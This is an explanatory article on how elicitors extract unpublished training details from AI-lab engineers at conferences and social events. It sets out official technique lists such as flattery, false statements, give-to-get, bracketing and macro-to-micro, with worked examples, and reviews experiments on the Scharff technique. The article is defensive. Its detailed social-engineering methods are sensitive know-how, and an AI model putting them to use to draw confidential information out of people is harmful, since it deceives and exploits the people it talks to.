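# Conversational elicitation of technical secrets at AI conferences and social events

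## What is elicitation, and how does it differ from ordinary shop talk?

In elicitation, one person (the elicitor) steers a conversation to obtain non-public information from another (the target) while hiding any interest in specific facts. Intelligence services use it, and so do companies that want to learn about their competitors.

In an invented example, an engineer from a large AI company is at a party during a machine-learning conference. A man who says he runs a small start-up complains to her that his team trained its model on its mathematics data twice, and now everyone tells him that anything beyond one pass is wasted money. "That's not right," the engineer says. "We do six on the maths and it's still helping at the end." The man laughs, says he should have hired her, and changes the subject to the food.

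She has just told him that her company repeats its mathematics data in training, how many times it does so, and that the repetition helps. Her company has published none of this, and by morning she may remember the food but not what she told him.

The FBI brochure *Elicitation Techniques* defines elicitation as getting information that is not readily available "without raising suspicion that specific facts are being sought". The party exchange fits this definition if the man came for the number. As far as the engineer could tell, the conversation was about somebody else's bad luck. The FBI adds that elicitation is easy to deny, and here the man could say he was only complaining about his own work.

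The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at American companies with access to classified information, uses slightly narrower wording. In DCSA's *Elicitation* (2021), the elicitor is after "predetermined information", which suggests someone who arrives with a list. Read strictly, that would exclude a person who chats with many people at an event and remembers whatever turns up. That reading is probably too strict, because DCSA also warns that foreign collectors want anything from project details to personal facts they can use later, and that small pieces gathered over a long time can add up to what they wanted, even when no single piece is classified.

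Sources also differ on who counts as an elicitor. The SECURE Center's guide for researchers, *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), treats elicitation as another name for foreign information collection. The FBI includes business competitors, and this wider usage fits AI better. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the threat to American AI companies comes from corporate rivals as well as from China, Russia and Persian Gulf states. The method itself can be harmless. The FBI's everyday example is a surprise party, whose organiser has to learn a friend's schedule and tastes without revealing why.

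### Interrogation, phishing, recruitment, eavesdropping

A suspect under interrogation knows that the questions have a purpose and can refuse to answer them. The engineer at the party had no question to refuse, because the man never asked about her work. He said something wrong about his own, and she corrected him.

Phishing means sending fake messages that trick people into typing a password or clicking a link. Phishers want access to a computer system so they can take secrets from it later. Elicitors can also work by email or telephone, but they want the person to tell them the secret directly. A click on a phishing link often leaves a log entry that a security team can find afterwards, while the only record of a remark at a party is what two people remember of it.

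A person recruited by a foreign service or a rival knows they are supplying information, whether for money, out of grievance or under pressure. Elicitation often comes before recruitment. NCIS, the US Navy's investigative service, wrote in a 2013 leaflet that foreign services typically use such conversations to judge who might make a suitable spy, based on what a person has access to and what might move them to hand it over. The FBI describes a stranger who complains about his own job to find out whether the other person is unhappy too. At that stage the target is still only chatting, and recruitment starts when somebody makes an offer and the target understands it.

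An elicitor uses conversation to get people to say something they otherwise would not have, while an eavesdropper needs no conversation with them and picks up only what they were going to say anyway. A former OpenAI engineer, for example, is accused of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and IANS notes that prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government.

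### The same words with a different purpose

If the man at the party really does run a start-up and really did waste a month, the same exchange would be shop talk. One of the sample lines that the FBI attributes to elicitors is also what an engineer with disappointing sensors would say. The speaker admits that his company's infrared sensors are accurate only 80% of the time at a certain distance, and asks whether the other company's are any better.

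The target often cannot tell elicitation from shop talk, because a question is evidence about the asker only if elicitors are more likely than curious people to ask it. If one in 200 strangers at a party were an elicitor (a made-up figure), and elicitors and curious researchers were equally likely to bring up repeated data, a stranger who brought it up would still have a one in 200 chance of being an elicitor. It would take other evidence to change that chance, such as a false name or a third conversation that drifts back to the same topic. In a leaflet, NCIS answers the question of how to know whether a chat is innocent with "You don't know, really," and asks readers not to become so wary that they stop making friends.

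Whether a conversation is elicitation depends on concealment as well as purpose. If someone wearing a rival company's badge openly asks the engineer how many passes her team makes over its data, he is not eliciting, because she can see what he wants to know and can decline to tell him. But if she tells him, her company loses the same information it would have lost to a spy. A rival's engineer may also ask out of curiosity and later find a use for the answer. The damage depends on what the target said and who can use it, not on whether the conversation was elicitation.

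### Weights, insights and trade secrets

A rough account of how language models are made helps explain why six passes over some mathematics might be worth anything. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the program predicts each next word or word fragment in text supplied by the developer, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. This is repeated over trillions of words, on thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers until it follows instructions and reasons usefully.

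Textbooks describe the general procedure, but much of the skill is in choices such as which text to use, how to clean it, how many times to repeat it, how to lay out the network, and what to reward. Companies learn which choices work by running expensive experiments, many of which fail.

The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls such answers algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes insights about pretraining, post-training, and running a finished model cheaply or well. It excludes the weights, the raw data, the computing hardware and anything already public.

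A model's weights are a file, and whoever copies it can run the model straight away. A company that obtains an insight still needs chips, data and engineers to build a model with it, but can apply it to one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are in certain respects worth more than any single model.

Weights and training recipes also differ in how they can leak. The parameter counts (numbers of weights) that developers report for the largest models have stayed near one trillion for three years, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. Reading a trillion numbers aloud at one per second would take more than 31,000 years, but a detail of a recipe, such as "six on the maths", takes about a second to say. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a different attack suits each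 form in which a recipe is held. It usually exists as code, as internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and elicitation targets those memories.

Some of the most important ideas in the field are also among the easiest to explain. Participants in a workshop that RAND held for the study said the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is compact enough that an idea like it could leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The twenty experts who took part were assessing what could happen, not counting actual leaks.

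"Trade secret" is a legal term that can apply to information in any of these categories. It means information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Weights, insights and customer lists can all be trade secrets, but an insight that the company has published in a conference paper cannot.

### Why the companies publish less

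Google's researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and anyone could build on it. The leading companies now release much less about their best systems. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Industry built over 90% of the notable models of 2025, so university models cannot fill much of the gap.

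Scores for openness have also dropped. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of that fall comes from stricter scoring. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers raised the bar on several indicators and added new ones that year. Other findings there depend less on the scoring. Six of the thirteen companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* records that Meta, once the highest scorer, published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4.

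The record of ordinary research papers is more mixed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) follows five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of empirical papers with an author from industry has declined notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen 14% since 2020, which it calls a slight decline. Industry papers now document their methods more fully than they used to. Companies still publish research, and the information they withhold is mostly about how they build the models they sell.

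Their reasons are commercial. The metascientist John Ioannidis and his team searched for papers from all 317 AI start-ups ever valued at a billion dollars or more, and found that more than half had never led one. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many such companies announce their work. In a Chinese news report on the study, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), the AI researcher Nur Ahmed explains that a drug company can publish a finding and still hold a patent on it, while an AI company usually gains little by disclosure. The transformer has become the cautionary example, because Google patented parts of it but, according to another researcher in the same article, nobody pays Google for it.

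The caution now extends to outsiders who test the models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what independent evaluators may publish because they fear the findings could reveal trade secrets.

All this widens the gap between what people in the field know and what they can read, and they are aware of it. NeurIPS, the field's largest academic conference, met in San Diego in December 2025. Afterward, the newsletter Sources asked attendees what everyone had been talking about (*Google's rise, RL mania, and a party boat*, 2025). Brian Wilt, head of data at the self-driving company Waymo, said his friends had mainly talked about how much research, probably unpublished, was going on inside the leading labs.

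### Where people talk

NeurIPS drew 5,231 people in 2016. In 2025, about 24,500 attended in San Diego alone (NeurIPS, 2025). The 2026 conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026).

During the day, much of the talk happens at poster sessions, where researchers stand beside a printed summary of their work and answer questions from passers-by. Most of the answers reveal no secrets, because the paper is already public. The awkward questions are follow-ups, such as whether the method still works at a larger scale or whether the company uses it in its own products. An author who has spent two hours explaining things to strangers may answer these too, out of habit.

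Companies and investors pay for many of the evening parties. The attendees who wrote to Sources described an invitation-only cruise for 200 people and a Hugging Face party with more than 2,500 registrations. An OpenAI employee complained of invitations to events with "like 750 people in a house". Not all hosts check their guests. ChinaTalk's *Reflections from NeurIPS, The World's Premier AI Conference* reports that at the 2023 conference, OpenAI held a closed reception in a small restaurant, while the French company Mistral served beer and pizza to anyone who came and took no names at the door.

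Such evenings resemble the setting that DCSA warns about, away from the workplace, where the target relaxes and there may be alcohol. IANS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all briefed their staff on the subject in 2026. Some of the advice is to keep away from people they don't know at industry gatherings, and not to sit drinking by themselves in a hotel bar. Avoiding strangers is hard at a conference, since meeting them is a large part of why people go. One attendee of the 2025 meeting, who blogs as akkikiki, arranged one-to-one chats with people he had found online and got more out of them than out of the presentations. But the OpenAI employee with the crowded invitations thought Twitter was more informative than being there.

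Between conferences, the same people meet at evening talks and reading groups, and some of them share houses. Ruiz and You, in *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*, describe the San Francisco Bay Area as once again a centre of communal living. According to To Vima, the tension between the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic began in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco, where Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, lived with his sister Daniela in 2016. Housemates who work for different companies may talk about work at breakfast without thinking of it as a professional exchange.

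## How do the catalogued techniques work on a specialist?

If the man at the party who complained about his mathematics data was an elicitor, he was using what the FBI calls a deliberate false statement, one of 21 techniques in its brochure. DCSA describes ten techniques, most of which overlap with the FBI's.

Each technique relies on an ordinary habit. The FBI names ten of these, including politeness to strangers, the wish to appear well informed about one's profession, and the urge to correct other people. DCSA adds complaining, sympathising, and saying too much when upset.

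Several of these habits are part of a researcher's job. Reviewers correct errors, supervisors explain things to beginners, and poster presenters are there to say more to anyone who shows interest. A specialist knows the details, so her slip is worth more than one from a colleague in sales. She may not notice it, because something her whole team has known for a year no longer feels like a secret. The Government of Canada's *Far From Home*, a security guide for travellers, warns that foreign services want information that looks unremarkable to the person who holds it, such as an organisational chart.

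Flattery, false statements, quid pro quo and bracketing deserve the closest look because they fit easily into technical conversation. The people, companies and figures in the examples below are invented.

### Flattery

People tend to say more about whatever they are praised for. The FBI's sample line, "I bet you were the key person in designing this new product," combines a compliment with a guess about what the listener did. The listener may accept the guess out of vanity and explain how he did the work, or correct it out of modesty. DCSA notes that flattery may lead people to boast or to credit others, and that either response gets them talking about the work.

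At a conference dinner, a woman tells an engineer that his company's new model is the first she has used that can follow a long contract to the end. She says he must have redesigned the whole network. He is embarrassed and says, "No, the network's the same as last year's. That was all Priya's team. They wrote thousands of practice questions about long documents."

He has been generous to a colleague and hasn't boasted. But the woman now knows that the improvement came from training data, and that a rival doesn't need to spend months looking for a new network design. She also knows whom to talk to next. If she wants more, she can say "Practice questions?" and wait. The FBI calls this word repetition, and it works because repeating a phrase sounds like interest and leaves the other person to keep talking.

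He could have said, "Thanks, I'll tell the team you liked it." That accepts the compliment without confirming or denying the guess. He could say the same thing whether the improvement came from the network, the data or a lucky accident, so the woman learns nothing from it.

### Deliberate false statements

Many people find it hard to leave a mistake uncorrected, and among researchers a correction is often a kindness. The elicitor makes a definite but wrong claim about a chosen subject and waits. If the correction is short, he can push back a little so that the target supports it with details. He does not need to know the right answer, or even be sure that his claim is wrong, since a specialist who agrees with it also gives him information.

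The FBI's example of a false statement is a remark that a certain process will never work and is just a dream of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DCSA says that false statements are often a modified form of criticism, and describes a variant in which the elicitor cites somebody else's paper. This variant suits a machine-learning conference particularly well because attendees spend much of their time there arguing about other people's papers.

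Suppose a visitor to a poster mentions a university paper on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. He says the paper found that the method stops helping on tasks longer than an hour, because the reward comes too late for the model to learn which step earned it. He adds, "So I suppose everyone's given up on that." The engineer beside the poster replies, "They only rewarded the final result. If you score the steps along the way, it keeps working. We got it up to a full day."

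She thinks she has criticised a weak paper, but the visitor has learned that her company trains on long tasks, that scoring the intermediate steps made this training work, and how far the method goes. A rival could have thought of scoring the steps without her help, but it could not have known that the experiment would succeed, which matters when each attempt is expensive. *Elicitation and Recruitment*, a leaflet from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, notes that such pieces of information can save the collector scarce research money.

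A safe reply would be "I'd have to read it again before I argued with it." People also often deflect with a question, but the question itself could give something away. If she asked how the rewards in the paper were set, she would draw attention to the part of the method that her company had changed.

### Quid pro quo and confidential bait

A person who receives a favour usually feels some pressure to return it, and information can be a favour. The FBI distinguishes two versions of this technique. In quid pro quo, the elicitor volunteers something about his own work and hopes to hear something similar in return. In confidential bait, he also labels it a secret, with an opening such as "just between you and me". The label adds to the pressure, because the natural return for a secret is another secret. DCSA treats the two as one technique, and the Government of Canada calls it "give to get".

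The trade is less equal than it feels, because the target cannot check the elicitor's information during the conversation. NCIS notes that it may be "true or not". It may also be out of date or already widely shared outside his supposed company. The information she gives in return will probably be true, since honest people do not prepare false secrets to trade.

NCIS also gives a sample line that contains nothing confidential. The speaker describes how his organisation handles a problem and asks how the other person's organisation would handle it, a question engineers often ask each other.

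Late in the evening, a man who says he works for a rival laboratory tells an engineer, off the record, that his lab's big training run has collapsed three times since October. The model suddenly gets much worse, nobody can find out why, and they lose a week each time. "Please tell me it isn't only us," he says. The engineer feels sorry for him. "We had that all spring," she says. "It was a few bad batches of code. We skip them automatically now."

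She has told him that her company had the same problem, what caused it, how the company fixed it, and that the training run took place in the spring. Even if his whole story is true, he told her only about a failure, not how to fix it.

"What a horrible autumn," she might have said instead. "I don't talk about our runs, so you'd be getting a bad bargain." This gives him the sympathy he asked for without revealing whether her own runs had ever collapsed. "I wish I could tell you how we fixed ours" sounds just as discreet, but it reveals that her team had the problem and fixed it. Refusing also has a drawback, because engineers at rival companies do help each other in good faith.

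### Bracketing

In bracketing, the elicitor offers a low and a high figure and lets the target say where the true one falls. Someone who would never tell a stranger a confidential number may see no harm in saying whether the stranger's guess is too high. In the FBI's example, the elicitor guesses that rates will rise to between five and 15 dollars, and the target replies, "Probably around seven dollars." In DCSA's example, the elicitor asks whether a system's range is between 10 and 15 kilometres, and the target may answer that it is at the high end or a little more.

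DCSA adds that the elicitor can adjust the bracket for the next target. This makes the technique much stronger. Suppose an elicitor wants to know how many tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) a company used to train its latest model. Rumour puts the figure between 10 and 40 trillion, and the true figure is 22 trillion. She asks three employees on three different evenings, and each truthfully says which half of the remaining range contains the figure.

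| Who answers | Middle of the range (trillion tokens) | Truthful reply | Range that remains | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 25 | | 10 to 40 | 30 |
| First employee | 25 | Lower half | 10 to 25 | 15 |
| Second employee | 17.5 | Upper half | 17.5 to 25 | 7.5 |
| Third employee | 21.25 | Upper half | 21.25 to 25 | 3.75 |

Each answer halves the width of the range, so *n* answers leave 30/2ⁿ trillion. Before she spoke to anyone, a guess at the middle could have been wrong by as much as 15 trillion, but after three answers it would be wrong by less than 2 trillion. In a real conversation she would use rounder numbers, so the range would shrink a little less evenly.

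None of the three employees gave her a figure. Each could honestly tell a security officer that he had only said which half of a range sounded right, and none knew about the other two conversations. The Government of Canada calls combining pieces of information from several colleagues in this way the "mosaic effect".

One wrong answer doesn't necessarily ruin the result. If the second employee misremembered and chose the lower half, the elicitor would be left with a range of 10 to 17.5 trillion, which excludes the true figure. But when she offered that range to the third employee, he might well say the figure was higher. She would then know that something was wrong, and would need another conversation or two to correct it.

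Economists have used a similar method openly for decades. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks people what their savings and property are worth. *The Effect of Unfolding Brackets on the Quality of Wealth Data* (Juster, Cao and colleagues, 2006) reports that roughly one in three people who own a given asset cannot or will not name an amount. The interviewer then asks whether the asset is worth more or less than a certain sum, and follows up with other sums. About 90% of those who had said they did not know then gave at least a range, as did about 40% of those who had refused. An earlier paper, *Unfolding brackets for reducing item nonresponse in economic surveys* (1995), reports that the method can cut completely missing answers by two-thirds.

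These people had agreed to an interview and knew the questions were about money, so the percentages do not carry over to a party. They do suggest that many people decide separately whether to refuse an exact figure and whether to refuse a range, and that bracketing works better on people who are unsure of a figure than on people who are unwilling to give it. Most of those who had refused to give a figure also refused to give a range.

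The figures in the question can also distort the answer. *Anchoring Effects in the HRS* argues that the first sum an interviewer mentions is likely to act as an anchor, pulling answers towards it. Some of the data that Juster and colleagues examined fit this. Among real estate owners who had said they did not know their property's value, the average was about $168,000 when the first sum was $2,500, and about $238,000 when it was $500,000. But only three of the ten kinds of asset and debt showed such a steady rise among people who did not know the amount, and Juster and colleagues concluded that the bias was not a major concern. They expect anchors to matter most when people have little idea of the answer. If so, an elicitor's bracket would distort a guess from the marketing department more than a reply from the engineer who assembled the data, which gives the elicitor another reason to ask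 the engineer.

An outsider's estimate can prompt an insider to reveal a limit on the real figure, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4. The company had not said what it spent on training the model, and people had speculated that it was about $100 million. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that when somebody asked Altman about this at an MIT event, he said it had cost more than that and did not elaborate. His answer made the rumoured figure a minimum, and Fortune (2024) later used the answer in an article on the rising cost of training. The question was asked openly rather than as elicitation, and Altman may have been happy for people to know.

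An employee who wants to give nothing away has to ignore the bracket and give the same reply to every guess, even a silly one, such as "We don't publish that, so I leave guesses alone." If he laughs at "one or two trillion" and turns serious at "twenty or so", he reveals which guess is closer.

### When a refusal gives the answer

An engineer who recognises these techniques may resolve never to tell a stranger anything true about her company's work, yet still give information away. If she denies false rumours because they annoy her but declines to comment on true ones, a stranger can infer which rumours are true.

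At dinner, someone asks about three rumours concerning her company's next model. Did they train it on video? "No," she says, laughing. Did a smaller model write most of the training text? "You know I can't talk about that." Have they stopped using computer code? "Of course not." She has kept to her resolution, but because she denied the other two rumours, everyone at the table can infer that the one about the smaller model is true.

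A specialist who declines to discuss a rumour only when it is true confirms it by declining. Suppose someone asks her about ten rumours, knowing that five are true but not which five. If she declines to discuss the five true ones and denies the five false ones, every refusal confirms a rumour. If she also declines to discuss one of the false ones, five of her six refusals are about true rumours, so a refusal raises the chance that a rumour is true from 50% to 83%. The chance stays at 50% only if she declines to discuss all ten.

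More generally, let *p* be the probability that the listener assigned to a rumour before she responded, and let *q* be the share of false rumours that she declines to discuss. If she always declines to discuss true ones, a refusal changes the probability to *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). Unless he was already certain either way, this equals *p* only when *q* is 1. To keep her refusals from giving anything away, she therefore has to give the same non-answer to true and false rumours. A listener who doesn't know her habits can test them by first raising a rumour he knows to be false and seeing whether she denies it.

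British public bodies face the same problem when people send them freedom-of-information requests. The law sometimes allows them to neither confirm nor deny that they hold the information. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains the practice in *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, which quotes several tribunal decisions. In a 2010 case involving the Metropolitan Police, the tribunal noted that if an authority tells one requester it holds nothing, a later requester who gets no such denial can "draw the obvious conclusion". In a 2012 case, the tribunal reasoned that the response would be almost pointless if authorities could not also give it when they held nothing, because giving it would then amount to admitting that they held the information.

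A truthful denial can itself be useful to a rival. In another request described in the ICO's guidance, someone asked the Ministry of Defence to list advanced weapons that it might or might not have. The tribunal accepted that a hostile power would benefit from learning that Britain lacked a capability, because it could then stop worrying about countermeasures. Similarly, when the engineer laughed at the rumour about video, she revealed to any rival at the table that a leading company was managing without video.

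A specialist can choose in advance which topics she won't discuss, whatever the answers are. She can't refuse to talk about her work at all, and if she denied every guess, true or false, she would be lying, and the company's next publication might expose her. "I don't talk about what we train on" is safe if she says it about every unpublished detail of the training data, including absurd suggestions and questions she couldn't answer anyway. One way to check such a rule is to ask whether an outsider who knew the rule and the question, but not the answer, could have predicted the refusal. If so, he learns nothing new from the refusal. She can still discuss anything the company has published, since repeating it gives nothing away.

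This is hard to do consistently. The same sentence means something different after a laugh than after a pause. If she talked freely about a topic in June but won't discuss it in September, a listener may conclude that something happened over the summer. Her colleagues also need to decline to discuss the same topics. In one of the ICO's examples, the Greater London Authority refused to say whether it held information about an official car for the Mayor. It argued that it always gave this reply to such requests, and the ICO agreed that a consistent approach was necessary.

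The rule also leaves false rumours uncorrected, and some of them do harm. An engineer who hears that her company trains its models on stolen medical records will want to deny it. Before issuing a public denial, the company can consider how people will interpret its silence about the next rumour, but she has only about two seconds to do so.

### Teaching, defending, complaining and confiding

Most of the other techniques in the two lists depend on four tendencies, although some could go under more than one.

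Several techniques exploit a specialist's wish to teach. An elicitor who feigns ignorance says he is new to the field and asks a beginner's question, then gradually harder ones. Eventually textbook knowledge isn't enough, and the specialist answers from her own experience. DCSA says that elicitors often use this technique in academia, where it puts a lecturer in a familiar frame of mind. DCSA also describes requests to review a paper or thesis. Most are harmless, but some are meant to get the reviewer to correct the work using knowledge from sensitive projects. A reviewer who writes "this fails on larger models" may be revealing the result of her company's unpublished experiment.

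Elicitors can also ask for help with somebody else's system. DCSA explains that a specialist who is comfortable discussing a foreign or civilian system may compare it with her own. For example, an engineer who is asked why a Chinese company's openly released model is so cheap to run might explain the design from the public paper and then add, "We do the same, except for the last step."

Criticism is useful to an elicitor because people want to defend their work. In one of the FBI's sample lines, the elicitor asks how a company won a contract when everybody knows that a competitor has better engineers. In another, the elicitor expresses disbelief: "There's no way you could design and produce this that fast!" DCSA notes that the critic may attribute the criticism to another source, with "I saw on the news" or "I heard". In a security brief for academic travellers, the FBI (2011) lists taking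 an opposing stand and disputing accuracy among its examples of elicitation.

In machine learning, an obvious criticism is that a model did well on a test only because the test questions had leaked into its training data. Honest researchers often make this serious charge. An engineer who wants to defend her company may respond by explaining exactly how it filters the data. She can point to any description of the filtering that the company has published. If there is none, the critic may be right to complain, but she still cannot answer him with unpublished details.

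An elicitor who wants to hear complaints can begin with one of his own. DCSA's example is "Boy I am so behind at work", which invites the other person to mention delays, staff shortages and lack of resources. The FBI's "good listener" needs less of an opening, because he listens patiently and sympathizes. An engineer who complains that half her team has left and the new chips will not arrive until March has revealed a good part of her company's schedule. The FBI also lists the provocative statement, such as "I could kick myself for not taking that job offer." The natural response is "Why didn't you?" Because the target asked the question, anything the elicitor says next looks like an answer.

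Other techniques, like quid pro quo, encourage the target to match what she hears. The elicitor may claim a shared hobby or background, or tell an extreme story in the hope that she will top it. He may also mention people he used to work with and pretend to know what they know, so that she feels she is talking to an insider. Citing a news report, real or invented, may make her think the information is already public. A leading question can also treat the information as already known. "Did you keep the old filter when you moved to synthetic data?" sounds like a question about the filter, but either yes or no would confirm the move to synthetic data (text written by another model).

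A few techniques on the FBI's list depend less on conversation between experts. Someone posing as a recruiter may phone the specialist to ask about recent projects, or an elicitor may hide two important questions among 20 dull ones in a survey. The elicitor can also question the specialist's friends, relatives or suppliers instead, who may know a lot without having been told what to keep secret.

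### Macro to micro

An elicitor can use any of these techniques within a longer conversation that moves in small steps from a broad subject to the one he cares about. The FBI calls this technique "macro to micro". In its example, the conversation goes from the economy to government spending, then to possible defence cuts, and then to what those cuts would do to the target's own programme. A good elicitor then reverses the order and returns to the broad subject.

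At a machine-learning conference, the conversation might begin with the price of electricity, then move to data centres and how hard it is for everyone to get enough chips. The elicitor asks, "Did that hold up your next model?" The specialist replies, "Only by two months. We split the training between two sites." "Clever," says the elicitor. "I don't know how anyone pays the electricity bill for even one." Five minutes later they are comparing their heating bills.

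The sensitive part took two sentences in the middle of a half-hour conversation. Returning to general topics probably helps because the next morning the engineer would mostly remember talking about electricity, though the FBI does not explain why it helps.

Each step follows naturally from the one before, so the change of subject may not seem odd. The important change is from "everyone" to "your". The engineer could have talked about the chip shortage all evening from what he had read in the newspapers. When asked about his own company's model, he could have said, "Everybody's waiting for chips," and let the conversation return to the shortage in general.

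### How the lists compare

The Canadian travel guide lists five warning signs of elicitation. Three match techniques described above: flattery, false statements and "give to get". A fourth is a stranger who emphasises shared interests and suggests meeting again to pursue them. The guide does not list bracketing or criticism.

The fifth sign, almost the reverse of feigned ignorance, is a stranger who seems to know a lot about the target's field. If he is an intelligence officer, according to the guide, his knowledge is probably shallow and just enough to bluff with. This suggests that a specialist could test him with a technical question or two. The test has limits at an AI conference, because plenty of investors and first-year students also know just enough to get through a conversation, and an engineer working for a rival would pass easily.

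Shorter official descriptions include even fewer techniques. Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, explains elicitation with only two in *Foreign Interference Threats to Canada's Democratic Process*, the false statement and "give to get". A House of Lords Library briefing (2026) quotes British government guidance from the National Protective Security Authority. The quoted guidance mentions seemingly casual conversations and requests for inside information, but spells out only one technique, the false statement.

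The American, Canadian and British services all warn about false statements. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently, but they seem to borrow from one another. The British and Canadian descriptions of the false statement use nearly the same words. The FBI and NCIS print an identical sample question about a brother who served in Iraq. The SECURE Center's 2025 guide for researchers refers readers to the FBI and DCSA.

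The lists appear to rest on practitioners' experience, and none of them cites a measurement. An investigator who has interviewed many targets may well know which approaches recur, but investigators seldom hear about approaches that the target never noticed or that failed too completely for anyone to report. A reader therefore cannot learn from the lists how often a false statement draws a correction, or whether flattery gets more out of a specialist than a plain question would. Researchers have begun to test some of this. *The A to Z of Information Elicitation*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, says that volunteering information can encourage others to do the same. It also notes that most of the people in such studies are undergraduates.

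## Do the techniques work in experiments?

Psychologists have mostly tested one method, the Scharff technique, in which a friendly interviewer appears to know most of the story already. It combines several techniques from the official lists, so the experiments mostly test them together.

Hanns Scharff worked in the textile industry in Johannesburg until the German military drafted him during a visit home. *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects* (May, 2017) describes how he came to question hundreds of captured American and British pilots. Scharff watched his colleagues' interrogations to see how the prisoners resisted, then developed his own conversational style. One prisoner, Colonel Hub Zemke, had no doubt that Scharff "did extract something" but hadn't "the slightest idea what".

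The prisoners tried to say little and to work out what the interrogator wanted, so that they could withhold it. But they saw no point in hiding what he already knew. Scharff could exploit this, because a prisoner who overestimated how much Scharff knew might tell him something new without meaning to.

Psychologists have turned his approach into five tactics. The interviewer is friendly throughout and asks few questions or none. He begins by telling the other person what he already knows, which creates what the researchers call the "illusion of knowing it all". When he needs a particular fact, he states it as a claim and waits for the other person to confirm or deny it. If he hears something new, he treats it as old or unimportant.

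At a party, a man using these tactics might tell an engineer what the press has reported about her company's next model, including its name and the data centre's location. If she added that the data centre had opened two months late, he would nod as if he already knew. Later he might say, "And you're still filtering the code by hand," and wait for her to agree or object.

### An informant with invented secrets

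Researchers can't ask volunteers to betray real secrets, so they give them invented ones. In the standard experiment, a participant reads about a group planning a bomb attack and plays an informant. The informant needs help from the police, so he has to tell them something. But he has ties to the group, or fears it, so he should not tell them everything. The participant then talks, usually by telephone, to an interviewer who already knows part of the story. In one of May's experiments, the participant had 24 facts, and the interviewer knew 12 of them.

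Afterwards, assistants who do not know the researchers' predictions listen to the recording and count the facts that were new to the interviewer. In most versions, the participant also fills in two checklists, marking the facts he thinks he revealed on the first and the facts he thinks the interviewer already had on the second. The researchers treat the facts he marked only on the first list as his estimate of what he gave away. He can therefore remember everything he said and still underestimate his contribution, because he thinks the interviewer already knew some of it.

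Most experiments compare the Scharff technique with the "Direct Approach", a mixture of open and specific questions based on a US Army manual. In May's version, the interviewer asked an open question, then three specific ones, repeating any the participant avoided, and finished with another open question.

### How much more do people reveal?

The first test, *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, divided 93 participants among three kinds of interview: the Scharff technique, open questions only, and specific questions only. All three produced about the same amount of new information. However, the Scharff participants found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted, and their estimates of how much they had revealed were lower than those of participants asked specific questions.

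May reports the researchers' explanation that the interviewers had mixed the story and the claims together in a rather disorganised way. The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result, but later experiments fit it. Once the interviewers told the whole story before making their claims, the technique began to produce more than direct questions did.

Oleszkiewicz (2016), in *Eliciting human intelligence*, reports three such experiments, with 60, 119 and 200 participants. In the largest, the technique had its biggest advantage with participants who played less willing informants. May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz (2014), in *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, also obtained more new information with it from 90 participants, and May did so again with another 93. In Norway, police informant handlers trained in the technique collected more information than untrained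 colleagues.

Two other experiments found no clear advantage. One is especially relevant to a company whose employees all go to the same conference. The researchers put 180 participants into groups of three to work together on the invented plot, and interviewers then spoke to each member alone. The Scharff technique and direct questions produced equal amounts of new information. The Scharff participants underestimated how much they had contributed and overestimated how much the other members of their group had revealed. Participants who had faced direct questions overestimated their own contribution.

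The other experiment used 37 Norwegian military intelligence officers as interviewers. About half of them first took a two-and-a-half-hour course in the Scharff technique, and the rest used whatever methods they liked. Each officer then interviewed two students, one after the other. The trained officers obtained an average of 4.9 new facts per interview, out of a possible 24, and the untrained officers obtained 4.2. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and could easily be chance in an experiment of this size. The trained officers finished sooner, after an average of 16 minutes instead of 20.

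The technique produced more new information in six of these nine experiments, with no reliable difference in the other three. In *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, Luke (2020) combined experimental results statistically and concluded that the technique elicits more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable, and leads people to underestimate what they have revealed. He also noted that researchers had not yet tested everything Scharff did and needed measures closer to practical results.

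The experiments are not fully independent of one another. Pär Anders Granhag, a psychologist at the University of Gothenburg, and Simon Oleszkiewicz, who wrote his thesis there, worked on many of them, often together. According to idw, a German science news service, the US government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group paid for two of the three studies in Oleszkiewicz's thesis but had no part in designing or running them.

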